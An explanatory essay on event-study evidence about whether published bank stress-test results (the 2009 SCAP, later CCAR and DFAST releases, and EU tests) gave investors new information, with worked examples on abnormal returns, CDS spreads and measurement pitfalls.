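# Did bank stress-test results tell markets anything new? The event-study evidence, and whether the method carries over to AI test disclosures

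## What stress tests publish and how an event study measures the response

A bank stress test is a supervisor's projection of what a severe recession would do to a bank. The supervisor writes a scenario, with paths for variables such as unemployment, house prices and interest rates, and estimates what the bank would lose on its loans and trading positions, what it would earn, and how much capital it would have left. Capital is mostly shareholders' money, which absorbs losses before depositors and lenders lose anything. For years supervisors mostly kept the results private. In May 2009 the US authorities published them bank by bank, partly to calm the financial crisis, and European supervisors followed in July 2010.

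Economists have disagreed ever since about how much new information those publications gave investors. Their main tool is the event study, which compares a price's movement around an announcement with its movement on ordinary days. The same question arises for the test results that developers and outside evaluators publish about AI models, and the bank studies help show the method's uses and limits.

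### What reaches the public

For the latest US stress test, the Federal Reserve (2026) published projections of how 32 large banks would fare if unemployment rose to 10 percent, house prices fell by 30 percent and share prices fell by 58 percent. Over nine quarters the banks would lose $708 billion, including $203 billion on credit cards. Their combined common equity tier 1 ratio, which measures the best-quality capital as a percentage of risk-weighted assets, would fall from 12.8 percent to a low of 11.2 percent and then recover to 12.7 percent. The results also include each bank's lowest projected ratio, such as 6.7 percent for First Citizens and 32.2 percent for Charles Schwab, against a regulatory minimum of 4.5 percent.

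Stress tests project losses under an unlikely scenario, so nobody expects the banks to lose $708 billion. The European Banking Authority's *2025 EU-wide stress test results* present the scenario as an extreme downside case, not the most likely outcome. The European Central Bank's *Stress-Testing Banks in a Crisis* (2010) puts the probability of the 2010 European scenario at roughly 5 percent in terms of economic growth. Investors learn something from the $708 billion figure only if it reveals how risky the banks' loans are today or how the supervisor intends to treat the banks.

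The Federal Reserve runs its own models on data from the banks, while European banks run the scenario themselves using a common method, and supervisors check and challenge their results. The EBA (2025) estimated that 64 banks would lose €547 billion in its scenario and that their capital ratio would fall by 3.7 percentage points, to 12 percent. It did not set a pass mark.

If a test has a pass mark, the supervisor can also publish a capital gap, the amount by which a bank's projected capital falls short of the minimum. The US test of 2009 required capital of 6 percent on one measure (tier 1) and 4 percent on a narrower one (tier 1 common). A bank with $500 billion of risk-weighted assets and a projected ratio of 3.2 percent on the narrower measure would fall short by 0.8 percent of $500 billion, or $4 billion. Ten of the 19 banks tested in 2009 had gaps, from $0.6 billion at PNC to $33.9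 billion at Bank of America. In 2026 no bank came close to having a gap. Because every bank gets the same verdict in the recent releases, any news in them must come from the size of the projected losses and ratios.

The table shows the releases that matter for the research. *Evaluating the Information in the Federal Reserve Stress Tests* (Flannery, Hirtle and Kovner, 2015) lists the nine US dates up to 2015.

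| Results released | Exercise | What came out |
|---|---|---|
| 7 May 2009 | SCAP (Supervisory Capital Assessment Program), US | Losses and capital gaps for 19 bank holding companies |
| 23 July 2010 | First EU-wide test with results by bank | Results for 91 banks, with their holdings of European government debt |
| 18 March 2011 | CCAR (Comprehensive Capital Analysis and Review), US | A description of the exercise, no results by bank |
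| 2011 | EU-wide test | Results by bank |
| 13 March 2012 | CCAR | Results by bank |
| 7 and 14 March 2013 | First DFAST (Dodd-Frank Act stress tests), then CCAR | Projected losses and capital, then the decisions on capital plans |
| 20 and 26 March 2014 | DFAST, then CCAR | The same, with 12 more banks |
| 2014 | Comprehensive Assessment, euro area | A review of bank assets combined with a stress test |
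| 5 and 11 March 2015 | DFAST, then CCAR | The same pair for 31 banks |
| 2016 and after | EU-wide tests | Results by bank |
| 1 August 2025 | Latest EU-wide test | Results for 64 banks, no pass mark |
| 24 June 2026 | Latest US test | Results for 32 banks |

The Federal Reserve released the DFAST results about a week before the CCAR results. Both tests used the same scenarios and the same projections of income and losses, but they made different assumptions about payouts to shareholders. For DFAST, the Federal Reserve held dividends at their recent level and assumed no share buybacks. For CCAR, it used the dividends and buybacks that each bank planned, and it could object to the plan. Investors therefore already knew the projected losses when the CCAR results came out, and the new information was mostly about payouts.

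The Federal Reserve's board voted 6–1 to change the US stress test again, by seeking comment on scenarios and models every year and averaging results over two years (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). If outsiders can study the models beforehand, more of the news should arrive before release day, and an event study of that day would miss what came earlier.

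### From a share price to an abnormal return

Suppose a bank's shares rise 4.2 percent on the day after its results appear. Some of that rise may have nothing to do with the bank, because the whole market went up. The first job is to estimate what the share would have done anyway. The researcher takes a stretch of ordinary days, the estimation window, and fits a line relating the share's daily return R to the market's daily return:

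R = a + b × market return

Here b is the share's usual sensitivity to the market, and a is its average daily return when the market stands still, normally close to zero. For each day around the release, the line gives a predicted return, and the abnormal return is what is left over:

abnormal return = actual return − (a + b × market return)

The market rose 1 percent. With a = 0 and b = 1.2, the bank's predicted return is 1.2 percent. Its shares rose 4.2 percent, so the abnormal return is 3.0 percent.

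News can leak a day early, and traders can take a day to react to it, so researchers usually add up abnormal returns over a short event window. The sum is the cumulative abnormal return, or CAR. Here are the same invented bank's returns over three days.

| Day | Market | Predicted | Actual | Abnormal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | +0.5% | +0.6% | +0.1% | −0.5% |
| First trading day after release | +1.0% | +1.2% | +4.2% | +3.0% |
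| Next | −2.0% | −2.4% | −1.9% | +0.5% |
| CAR | | | | +3.0% |

On the last day the shares fell, but by less than they normally would have given the market's fall, so the abnormal return was positive.

Whether a three-day CAR of 3.0 percent is statistically significant depends on how much the share's return normally varies around its predicted value. If the daily abnormal return has a standard deviation of 1 percent and the days are independent, a three-day sum has a standard deviation of 1 × √3, or about 1.7 percent. The CAR is then 1.7 standard deviations from zero, a little short of the 1.96 that economists conventionally require for significance at the 5 percent level. Measured over a single day, the same 3.0 percent would be three standard deviations from zero, because a shorter window includes less noise, though it may also miss some of the response to the news. In a crisis, when the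 daily standard deviation might be 2 percent, the three-day CAR would be less than one standard deviation from zero.

When many banks get their results at once, eighteen bank shares that jump on the same afternoon are also not eighteen independent pieces of evidence, because anything else that moves bank shares that afternoon moves all of them. *The Information Value of the Stress Test and Bank Opacity* (Peristiani, Morgan and Savino, 2010), the first study of the 2009 release, reduces this problem by comparing portfolios of banks instead of treating each bank as a separate trial.

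Each of these steps involves a choice that can affect the result. Peristiani and colleagues used July 2006 to June 2007 as their estimation window so that the crisis would not distort a and b. But a bank's sensitivity to the market in 2006 may be a poor guide to its sensitivity in 2009, and a standard deviation from a calm year makes an average day in 2009 look unusual. Flannery and colleagues used the 120 days ending ten days before each release, and a model of normal returns that also allows for the different behaviour of large and small companies. For 2009, that window includes the worst of the turmoil, and the tested banks' average CAR was not significant. It was significant when Flannery and colleagues estimated normal returns from the months after the release instead.

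The studies also use different three-day windows for the 2009 results, which supervisors released at 5 p.m. on Thursday 7 May, after the market had closed. Peristiani and colleagues measured 6 to 8 May. Flannery and colleagues centred their window on the first trading day after the release, so they measured 7, 8 and 11 May. For the same announcement and nearly the same banks, Peristiani and colleagues found an unweighted average cumulative abnormal return (CAR) of 7.9 percent, while Flannery and colleagues found 2.4 or 3.3 percent, depending on the estimation window. I would not read much into the exact size of any single CAR in this literature, though both studies found the same direction.

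The choice of market index can also hide part of the reaction to news. Peristiani and colleagues used an index of financial companies weighted by market value, so large banks counted heavily in it. If a release is good news for every big bank, the index rises too, and the method subtracts part of the reaction it is meant to measure. Peristiani and colleagues reran the analysis with an equally weighted index and got similar results.

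### What credit default swaps add

A share price reflects the interests of shareholders only. For creditors, researchers turn to credit default swaps (CDS), contracts that insure a borrower's debt against default. The CDS spread is the yearly premium in basis points, or hundredths of a percentage point, so at a spread of 200 it costs $200,000 a year to insure $10 million of debt. The calculation follows the one for shares:

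abnormal change = actual change in spread − (a + b × change in a CDS index)

If b is 1.5 and the index falls by 10 basis points, the predicted change in the bank's spread is −15 basis points. If the spread actually falls by 40, the abnormal change is −25. Unlike with shares, a negative abnormal change is good news. Peristiani and colleagues used changes in the spread itself, relative to an index of 124 financial firms, while Flannery and colleagues used percentage changes. A fall of 20 basis points is 10 percent of a spread of 200 but 40 percent of a spread of 50, so the two sets of results cannot be compared directly.

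Event studies look at CDS spreads as well as share prices because creditors and shareholders want different things. Creditors care whether the bank will default and how much they would get back. They do not care about dilution, the shrinking of existing owners' stakes when a bank sells new shares. If a supervisor orders a bank to fill a capital gap with new shares, existing shareholders may lose while creditors gain a thicker cushion, in which case the share price and the CDS spread both fall. If the release instead reveals worse loans than investors had thought, the share price falls and the spread rises.

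Peristiani and colleagues used credit spreads to separate the effects of two announcements from the last week of February 2009. Ben Bernanke, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, told Congress that he saw no reason to nationalise banks when it was not necessary, and the Treasury set out the terms on which it would put capital into banks that fell short. The terms mattered mainly to shareholders because they determined dilution, whereas nationalisation threatened creditors too. Spreads on the weaker banks fell, which suggests that Bernanke's reassurance was at least part of the cause.

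The argument is neat, but the paper acknowledges that a rising share price can itself pull CDS spreads down. The samples are also small. The paper had usable CDS contracts for only 15 banks. Flannery and colleagues had 10 to 16 tested banks, depending on the date, and only six untested ones, too few for a comparison group.

### Only the surprise should move the price

So far the method has treated a release as if it came out of nowhere. That suits an unexpected takeover bid. It does not suit stress tests. On 9 June 2026 the Federal Reserve (2026) announced that results would follow on 24 June at 4 p.m., and in 2009 the authorities published their methodology two weeks before the results. Investors had time to make their own estimates and to trade on them. The price just before the release already contains those estimates, and what should move it is the difference:

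surprise = published result − expected result

A bad result can therefore raise a share price if investors expected a worse one. Suppose investors would value the bank with the $4 billion gap at $30 billion if it had no gap. They think each dollar of gap costs existing shareholders 50 cents, because the bank will have to sell new shares cheaply. Before the release they expect a gap of $10 billion, so they value the bank at $25 billion. When the supervisor publishes a gap of $4 billion, the bank fails the test, but its value rises to $28 billion, a gain of 12 percent. If investors had expected exactly $4 billion, the price would not have moved.

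Now put a second bank beside it, also worth $30 billion without a gap, from which nobody expected one. The supervisor publishes a gap of $1 billion and its value drops to $29.5 billion, a loss of 1.7 percent. Anyone who compared these two banks by their published gaps alone would conclude that investors like large gaps. Allowing for expectations restores the sensible relation, which Peristiani and colleagues write as a regression across banks:

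CAR = c + d × (gap − expected gap) + noise

They predict that d is negative, so a bank loses value when its gap is larger than investors expected. The actual 2009 results resembled the first bank's. The gaps totaled $75 billion, below the consensus forecast of $100–200 billion, and the shares of the banks with gaps rose.

The expected gap is hard to measure. The supervisor publishes the actual gap and the exchange publishes the price, but nobody publishes what investors as a whole believed about each bank the evening before. A researcher has to use a stand-in, such as analysts' forecasts or an earlier price movement, and an error in the stand-in becomes an error in the measured surprise.

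This makes a flat response hard to interpret. Investors may have guessed the result, or they may have thought the test too lenient to be worth trading on. Half the banks may also have done better than expected and half worse, so that large gains and losses cancelled out in the average. Flannery and colleagues therefore also average the absolute value of each CAR. And if investors worked out the result over the preceding weeks, for instance from the published methodology, the exercise did inform them, but on days outside the window.

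## The 2009 US results: separating news from what investors expected

Peristiani and colleagues estimated the capital gap investors expected at each bank in May 2009 from how its shares had moved in late February. The government had made announcements then that should have mattered only to banks likely to fall short of capital. The researchers reasoned that the more a bank's shares jumped, the larger the gap investors expected it to have. Most of their evidence that the results contained news depends on this inference.

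### Black boxes and open books

They also wanted to know how well outsiders can judge a bank, which economists had argued about for years. Morgan (2011) describes the two sides in *Stress Test Success and Bank Opacity*. In earlier work he had found that bond-rating agencies disagreed more about banks than about any other kind of firm except insurers. He concluded that banks are partly "black boxes", where money flows in and out but outsiders cannot fully see the risks the bank takes in between. Mark Flannery, Simon Kwan and Mahendrarajah Nimalendran had found that banks' earnings were smoother and easier to predict than other firms', and called banks "boring".

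The 2009 results offered a way to test how much investors already knew about the banks. If banks are opaque, investors should have been surprised both by which banks were short of capital and by the size of the shortfalls. If banks are transparent, neither should have surprised them, because they could have worked out both from public information. In an intermediate case, investors would have known which banks were short of capital but not by how much.

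Earlier research gave little reason to expect news from bank supervisors. According to Peristiani and colleagues, ordinary bank examinations had added little or nothing to forecasts of bank performance that already used market indicators. But ordinary examiners assess the current condition of one bank at a time. In 2009 supervisors looked two years ahead and put 19 banks through the same scenario at once, so they could challenge a bank whose loss estimates looked implausible compared with its competitors'.

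### The four events

The study measures share-price reactions to four events, each over three days.

The government announced the stress test on 10 February 2009, in a seven-page fact sheet on its plan for the financial system. One page covered the test and the Capital Assistance Program, which offered government capital to banks that could not raise enough from private investors. It gave little detail beyond the requirement that every bank with more than $100 billion of assets take the test.

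The clarification took three days, 23 to 25 February. On the first day, the government said it presumed banks would stay in private hands. On the second, Bernanke reassured Congress about nationalisation and said the test would not be pass or fail. On the third, the Treasury published the terms of its capital offer, including the price at which its preferred shares would convert into ordinary ones.

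On 24 April the Federal Reserve published a 20-page paper on the methodology, which analysts could use to try to predict the results. The results followed on 7 May.

The study covers 18 of the 19 tested banks, because GMAC, the former finance arm of General Motors, had no traded shares. Peristiani and colleagues split the 18 into nine with capital gaps and nine without, and used the same groups for all four events, even though supervisors did not reveal the gaps until the last one. A difference between the two groups in February therefore suggests that investors could already tell them apart. The study also follows the next 50 largest listed banks, which were not tested.

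Each cell in the table shows the average CAR in percent, first with banks weighted equally and then with banks weighted by market value.

| | Announcement | Clarification | Methodology | Results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banks with gaps | −1.2 / +1.2 | +24.6 / +16.8 | −3.9 / +2.4 | +12.8 / +10.1 |
| Banks without gaps | −1.3 / −0.4 | +1.9 / −0.1 | +3.2 / +0.5 | +3.1 / −2.2 |
| Next 50 banks | −4.3 / −1.1 | −0.2 / −1.0 | −5.4 / −3.0 | +2.5 / −0.3 |

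After the clarification, shares in the banks that later turned out to have gaps rose by 17 to 25 percent more than the model predicted, while shares in the others hardly moved. Investors must have had a good idea in February of which banks were weak. The shares of the two groups had already diverged in January, a month before the government announced a test.

The gain when the results came out is harder to explain, because supervisors had just told these nine banks that they needed more capital. Morgan writes that he and his coauthors were surprised by it at first. The likely reason is that the total capital gap of $75 billion was smaller than forecasters had expected. Treasury Secretary Timothy Geithner said that day that the results were less acute than some had expected, partly because markets had improved and banks had already raised capital.

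The results for banks without gaps are harder to interpret. Their average CAR at the results was +3.1 percent with equal weights and −2.2 percent with value weights, both significant at the 1 percent level. Peristiani and colleagues take the change of sign to mean that there was no real response, and conclude that investors already knew these banks would pass. That may be right, but two highly significant results in opposite directions also suggest that the bar for significance was too low. Estimating normal returns from the calm year before the crisis would lower it. In the announcement window, an average of −1.2 percent across the 18 tested banks over three days counts as significant at the 5 percent level, though that was a very small movement for bank shares in February 2009.

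The negative value-weighted figure may also come partly from the index, which gives large banks more weight. If Bank of America and Wells Fargo jump, they raise the index, so JPMorgan Chase, the largest bank without a gap, can show a negative abnormal return even on a day when its shares rise.

The only reaction to the methodology paper that holds under both weightings was among banks that the supervisors had not tested. Their shares fell 3 to 5 percent more than predicted. The authors suggest that investors learned from the paper how supervisors might judge those banks.

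### From the gap to the surprise

If the results contained news about the size of the gaps, banks with unexpectedly large gaps should have done worse than the others. The published gaps alone show no such pattern. The last column of the next table uses later estimates of each bank's CAR from *Banking stress test effects on returns and risks* (Sahin, de Haan and Neretina, 2020).

| Bank | Gap, $ billion | Gap, % of assets | CAR at the results |
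|---|---|---|---|
| Bank of America | 33.9 | 1.46 | +22.1% |
| Wells Fargo | 13.7 | 1.07 | +14.7% |
| GMAC | 11.5 | 6.41 | not traded |
| Citigroup | 5.5 | 0.30 | +15.3% |
| Regions Financial | 2.5 | 1.76 | +12.5% |
| SunTrust | 2.2 | 1.23 | +16.7% |
| KeyCorp | 1.8 | 1.84 | −0.9% |
| Morgan Stanley | 1.8 | 0.29 | −4.1% |
| Fifth Third | 1.1 | 0.92 | +57.5% |
| PNC | 0.6 | 0.21 | +18.9% |

Bank of America's gap was seven times PNC's relative to assets, yet its shares gained slightly more. Morgan Stanley had one of the smallest gaps, and its shares lost ground. Peristiani and colleagues, using their own estimates, also found no clear relation between gap size and returns. In a regression of the 18 returns on the size of the gap, the coefficient is slightly positive but not significant, and the adjusted R² (the share of the differences between banks that the regression accounts for, with a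 penalty for extra variables) is about zero. On its own, this result would suggest that investors already understood the banks' condition and that the stress tests contained no news.

What they need is the expected gap, and this is where the clarification comes in. They assume that it helped a bank in proportion to the gap investors expected. A bank that nobody expected to fall short had no reason to fear nationalisation because of the test, and no use for the government's capital. In symbols, with the noise terms left out:

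CAR at results = c + d × (gap − expected gap)

expected gap = e + f × CAR at clarification

Putting the second line into the first gives an equation in which a researcher can measure everything:

CAR at results = constant + d × gap − d × f × CAR at clarification

The authors expect d to be negative and f to be positive, which would give the clarification return a positive coefficient. In support of the second line, they found that banks with larger clarification returns did have larger gaps. Each extra percentage point of return was associated with a gap larger by about 0.04 percent of assets, which was significant at the 5 percent level. They used a Tobit regression, which suits data with many zeros, such as these, where half the banks had a gap of zero.

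When the regression includes the clarification return, the coefficient on the gap is now −1.09 and significant at the 5 percent level. The coefficient on the clarification return is 1.06, and the adjusted R² rises to 0.62.

The −1.09 is easy to misread, because it applies to gaps measured in tenths of a percent of assets. The paper does not state the unit, but the averages give it away. A fitted regression has to reproduce the average return when one puts in the average of each variable. The average gap of the 18 banks was 0.50 percent of assets, or 5.0 tenths, and the average clarification return was 13.26 percent:

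−0.67 − 1.09 × 5.0 + 1.06 × 13.26 = 7.9

That is the average CAR at the results. If the gap were in whole percentage points, the answer would be 12.8.

Bank of America's gap was 14.6 tenths of a percent of its assets, which lowers its predicted return by 1.09 × 14.6, or 15.9 percentage points. PNC's gap of 2.1 tenths lowers its predicted return by 2.3 points. The regression would predict no movement at the May results if Bank of America's shares had gained about 16 percent at the February clarification, and PNC's about 3 percent. The authors interpret a larger gain in February as a sign that investors had feared a larger gap and were relieved in May.

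The authors conclude that banks were only partly opaque, because investors already knew which banks had gaps but learned something from the size of the gaps.

One piece of evidence for the second conclusion is weaker than it looks. The authors add a variable marking the banks without gaps and find that it is not significant. But its coefficient is 10 points, with a margin of error from about −7 to +27, so passing the test could have been worth a great deal to a bank's shareholders without the regression detecting it. The different reactions to the clarification are much better evidence that investors could tell the two groups apart.

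### Whether the February return measures expectations

The regression has 18 observations, and its measure of expectations is itself a share-price reaction. That creates several problems.

The measure was ten weeks old when the results came out. Between 25 February and 7 May, investors read the methodology paper, markets recovered and some banks raised capital, so investors probably expected a different gap for each bank by May. The February return also combines the expected gap with the value of the government's capital offer.

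The regression coefficients allow a rough check of the paper's explanation that the clarification return matters only because it reflects expectations. Ten extra points of clarification return raise the predicted return at the results by 10.6 points, and shrinking the gap by 1 percent of assets would have nearly the same effect. If the explanation is right, ten extra points must mean that investors expected an extra gap of about 1 percent of assets. The actual gaps rose by only 0.4 percent of assets for every ten points, so investors would have had to expect gaps about 2.4 times as large as the real ones, or roughly $180 billion in total. That is near the top of the forecast range of $100–200 billion, so the explanation is possible. If investors expected much less, something else must have linked the two returns.

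One candidate is the banks' sensitivity to the market, the b in the formula for abnormal returns. Suppose a weak bank's shares became much more sensitive during the crisis than they had been in 2006. The study would then use too low a b, and some of the bank's ordinary response to the market would be counted as abnormal:

measured CAR = true CAR + (true b − estimated b) × index return over the window

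If the index rose in both windows, the same banks would show high returns both times, for a reason unrelated to expected gaps.

This can explain both the positive coefficient on the clarification return and the negative coefficient on the gap. In an invented example with three banks, the index rises 10 percent in each window and the results contain no news. At the clarification, the bank with a gap also gains 15 percent because its shareholders no longer fear nationalisation.

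| Bank | Gap, % of assets | b too low by | CAR at clarification | CAR at results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| B | 0 | 1 | 10% | 10% |
| C | 1 | 1 | 10 + 15 = 25% | 10% |

These figures fit the following equation exactly:

CAR at results = CAR at clarification − 15 × gap

In the study's units, the coefficients would be 1 on the clarification return and −1.5 on the gap, not far from the study's estimates of 1.06 and −1.09. The gap's coefficient is negative in this example only because it cancels the relief in bank C's February return, and that relief did not happen again in May.

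The example shows that the regression cannot rule this explanation out, but the original study does not report how far the index moved in the two windows or how each bank's sensitivity changed after 2007, so we cannot tell whether the explanation is true. Sahin and colleagues estimate that the tested banks' average sensitivity to the S&P 500 rose from 1.79 before the stress-test announcement to about 2.7 in the weeks after it. The original study used an index of financial shares instead, and sensitivity to that index may not have risen as much, because it contains the same troubled banks. The error would also have to be larger for the banks with gaps. That seems likely for companies whose survival was in doubt, but it is a guess.

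A researcher could check this by estimating b from days in early 2009 outside the event windows, or by adding each bank's change in sensitivity to the regression. Analysts' forecasts of each bank's gap would be better still, because they do not come from share prices. Peristiani and colleagues mention that option but choose the market-based measure.

The journal version, *The Information Value of the Stress Test* (Morgan, Peristiani and Savino, 2014), does not remove the problem. It reports the same main findings and, according to Sahin and colleagues, keeps the estimation period of July 2006 to June 2007. Its abstract is more cautious, however. The 2010 abstract said the findings suggested that the stress test had helped quell the financial panic, while the 2014 abstract said only that they were consistent with the test having produced valuable information about banks.

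### Other estimates of the same days

Sahin and colleagues remeasured the reactions with an estimation window of up to 255 trading days that ended shortly before each event and so included much of the crisis. They compared the banks with the whole S&P 500 instead of an index of financial companies. Their average CARs are larger than the original ones. At the clarification, they find +31.6 percent for banks with gaps and +10.7 percent for the others. Both are significant, the second only at the 10 percent level. At the results, they find +17.3 and +11.3 percent, neither of which is significant.

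A gain of 17 percent can fail to be significant because bank shares move together. Suppose each of nine banks has a three-day CAR with a standard deviation of 12 percent. If the nine are independent, their average has a standard deviation of 12 / √9, or 4 percent, and a gain of 17.3 percent is more than four standard deviations from zero. If the correlation between any two banks is 0.5, the calculation is:

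12 × √((1 + 8 × 0.5) / 9) = 8.9 percent

The same gain is now 1.9 standard deviations from zero, just short of significance. Sahin and colleagues correct for bank shares moving together and for the extra volatility around the events. The original study's use of portfolios also reduces the first problem, but a portfolio's behaviour in 2006 is a poor guide to how closely bank shares moved together in 2009. In an earlier version of *Banking stress test effects on returns and risks*, Neretina, Sahin and de Haan (2014) say that their finding contradicts the original one. They also report that returns around the release of the results remain insignificant when they switch to the calm estimation period and keep the correction.

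This is a serious objection to the claim that the results raised the share prices of banks with gaps. When bank shares are this closely correlated, their average return over three days is little better evidence than a single observation. The objection is weaker against the regression, which depends on differences between banks. A shock that lifts all bank shares affects those differences only if some banks are more sensitive to it than others.

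The bank-level estimates show that the averages also depend heavily on two banks. Fifth Third's shares gained 57.5 percent when the results came out, and shares of Capital One, which had no gap, gained 43.3 percent. Without these two banks, the average gain falls from about 17 to 12 percent for banks with gaps and from about 11 to 7 percent for the others. With so few banks, one return that large can substantially change a regression. Capital One's gain is also hard to reconcile with the idea that investors had nothing left to learn about the banks that passed.

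A change in sensitivity might itself be evidence of news, because a bank's shares should become less sensitive to the market when investors worry less about its survival. Sahin and colleagues find that sensitivity after the results was about 0.23 lower than before the announcement, and they infer that investors had expected worse results. Neretina and colleagues attribute the fall to the banks without gaps. The estimate is significant only at the 10 percent level, and the period "after the results" runs until shortly before the next stress-test announcement, in November 2010. Other events that affected banks in those 18 months could also explain the fall.

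### Creditors

Credit default swaps showed a similar pattern when the results were released. Peristiani and colleagues find that spreads on banks with gaps fell by 51 or 52 basis points more than their model predicted, depending on the weighting, while spreads on the others rose by 7 or 8. The difference of 59 basis points is significant at the 5 percent level, although only six banks with gaps had usable contracts. Shares and creditors' claims both gained value, which fits results that were better than investors had feared. If the news had only been that shareholders would pay for a larger capital buffer, share prices should have fallen.

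Flannery and colleagues report that the ten banks with capital shortfalls and several others raised $100 billion of common equity after the test, and that only GMAC, later renamed Ally Financial, drew on the Treasury's offer. Creditors who foresaw this on 8 May had reason to accept a lower premium, because the new equity would absorb losses before they did.

Sahin and colleagues find that spreads fell for every bank in their sample when the results came out, by an average of 55 basis points for banks without gaps and 115 for banks with them. Only the first figure is statistically significant. The choice of index probably explains why the banks without gaps look so different in the two studies. The original study compares each bank with other financial companies, so its estimates leave out any fall in spreads across the whole industry. The later study compares banks with a broad index of North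 American companies, so its estimates include an industry-wide fall. If the index does explain the difference, creditors became less worried about all the large banks, especially those with gaps.

The two studies disagree about the clarification. The original study found that spreads on banks with gaps fell by 29 to 45 basis points relative to the others, which its authors interpreted as evidence that Bernanke's remarks had reassured creditors. More than half of the 45-point difference came from a 24-point rise in spreads on the other banks, while spreads on banks with gaps fell by 21. Sahin and colleagues find no significant change for either group, and attribute the disagreement to the contracts used. The original study used swaps that also pay out when a borrower restructures its debt, but with limits on which bonds the buyer can hand over. Sahin and colleagues used a different kind, and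 argue that nationalisation would not have caused further losses on those contracts. The evidence that Bernanke reassured creditors depends on one type of contract and a small number of banks.

Bond returns provide evidence that does not depend on swap contracts. In *Information asymmetry in US banks and the 2009 bank stress test*, Quijano (2014) studied bank bond returns and concluded that the results reduced information asymmetry, the advantage insiders have over outsiders in judging a bank. This supports the view that the results contained news, though bond prices on those days were exposed to the same market movements as share prices.

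Evidence from credit ratings is closer to the original argument that banks are black boxes, which began with rating agencies disagreeing about them. *Stress testing programs and credit risk opacity of banks* uses the same kind of disagreement to measure opacity around stress tests from 2009 to 2019, and finds less opacity after the US results came out. Ratings do not move with the stock market from day to day, so this evidence avoids the problem with b. But it pools a decade of tests, so it cannot show how much the first one contributed.

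The first stress test may well have been unusual. Morgan describes a later study by Flannery, Kwan and Nimalendran, the economists who had called banks boring, which found that their measures of opacity rose dramatically during the crisis. Banks that are fairly easy to assess in ordinary years may become hard to assess in a panic. If so, investors in May 2009 could have learned more from a stress test than investors in a calmer year could have learned from identical results.

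## Later US results: measuring reactions that cancel out on average

After 2009, US results came out in calmer markets and on dates that investors knew in advance. Flannery and colleagues argue that an ordinary event study can fail to detect the news in such releases, because the gains of banks that beat expectations cancel the losses of banks that fall short.

Suppose four banks have CARs of +3, −3, +3 and −3 percent. Their mean CAR is zero, the same as if investors had ignored the release. Their mean absolute CAR, which drops the signs before averaging, is 3 percent. That figure should be compared with the same measure for ordinary three-day windows rather than with zero, because shares move a little in any three days and an absolute value is never negative. If these four banks normally move by 1 percent in either direction, the release tripled the usual movement.

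### Nine releases from 2009 to 2015

Flannery and colleagues applied this measure to all nine US releases up to March 2015. Their sample had 17 tested banks at first and 23 from 2014, plus 39 to 53 untested banks with more than $10 billion of assets. Their three-factor model of normal returns accounts for the market's movement, company size, and the gap in returns between shares priced low and those priced high relative to the companies' accounting value.

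The table gives their results for the tested banks, in percent. Extra trading is the volume above what the model predicted from market-wide trading, divided by the bank's total number of shares. An asterisk marks significance at the 5 percent level.

| Release | Mean CAR | Mean absolute CAR | Absolute CAR in ordinary times | Extra trading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCAP 2009, baseline before | +2.41 | 9.53 | 6.48 | 7.19* |
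| SCAP 2009, baseline after | +3.33* | 9.38* | 2.72 | 10.73* |
| CCAR 2011 | −2.23* | 2.39* | 1.62 | 0.77* |
| CCAR 2012 | +4.29* | 4.29* | 1.81 | 2.72* |
| DFAST 2013 | +0.82 | 1.66* | 1.22 | 0.24 |
| CCAR 2013 | −0.32 | 1.45 | 1.22 | 0.07 |
| DFAST 2014 | −0.37 | 1.86* | 1.03 | 1.02* |
| CCAR 2014 | −0.91* | 1.21 | 1.03 | 0.31* |
| DFAST 2015 | +2.04* | 2.13* | 1.08 | 0.29 |
| CCAR 2015 | +1.55* | 1.77* | 1.08 | 0.52* |
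| All, with baseline after for 2009 | +0.87* | 2.75* | 1.52 | 1.62* |
| All except 2009 | +0.60* | 2.04* | 1.31 | 0.71* |

The mean absolute CAR was above its ordinary level on all nine dates, significantly on seven. The 2.75 percent average, like the other figures in that column, measures total movement, although the paper's text calls them "excess" returns. The ordinary level was 1.52 percent, so the excess was 1.23 percentage points, or 0.73 points without 2009. For a bank worth $60 billion, about the average among the tested banks, 0.73 percent is roughly $440 million.

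Subtraction understates the effect of the news, however, because news and ordinary noise sometimes push a share in opposite directions. If the two are independent and follow bell curves, their squares add up:

ordinary² + news² = total²

1.31² + news² = 2.04²

news = 1.56 percent

By this estimate, the news moved a typical tested bank's shares by about 1.6 percent, assuming nothing else unusual happened on those days.

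Like the mean CAR, the absolute CAR for 2009 is significant only when the baseline is the calmer months after the release. Before the release, the tested banks' returns over three days typically differed from the model's predictions by 6.48 percent, compared with 2.72 percent afterward. Neither baseline is neutral, because some of the turmoil in the earlier one had eased by May, and the later one includes any calm the stress test itself brought. Using the earlier baseline reduces the number of significant dates from seven to six.

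In all three years from 2013 on, the DFAST results moved shares more than the CCAR results that followed about a week later. Flannery and colleagues suggest that this is because DFAST came first, which would fit the overlap between the two exercises. However, the differences are small and come from only three pairs of dates.

### How much cancelling there was

Positive and negative reactions cancel out less often than the argument for the method suggests. The mean CAR was already significant on six of the nine dates, using the later baseline for 2009. With absolute values, the reactions to the 2013 and 2014 DFAST results also become significant, but the reaction to the 2014 CCAR results no longer is.

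The two averages together show how far gains and losses offset each other. Let G be the average gain per bank, counting banks that fell as zero, and L the average loss, counting banks that rose as zero. Then:

G − L = mean CAR

G + L = mean absolute CAR

For DFAST 2014, G is about 0.7 percent and L about 1.1 percent, which resembles the four-bank example. For CCAR 2012, G is 4.3 percent and L is zero, so every tested bank gained or was unchanged. The 2011 release, CCAR 2014 and both 2015 releases were nearly as one-sided. Gains and losses offset each other substantially only in 2009, on both dates in 2013 and for DFAST 2014.

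When nearly all banks move in the same direction, the absolute measure adds little to the ordinary one, and unrelated news that moves all bank shares at once can distort it just as much. The three-factor model has no factor for banks as a group, so much of that movement would appear as abnormal returns.

The 2015 DFAST release shows how much correlation between banks' returns could matter. The ordinary absolute CAR of 1.08 percent implies that a single bank's three-day CAR has a standard deviation of about 1.35 percent. How unusual the release's mean absolute CAR of 2.13 percent was lies somewhere between two extremes. If the 23 banks moved independently, it would be about six standard errors above normal. If they moved identically, it would be as likely as a single bank moving 2.13 percent, which would happen in about one ordinary window in nine.

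Flannery and colleagues' main significance test treats the banks as independent observations. They report that Charles Corrado's rank test gave similar results, but they don't print the figures. That helps, because Corrado's test compares the average with its own day-to-day variation and so allows for banks moving together.

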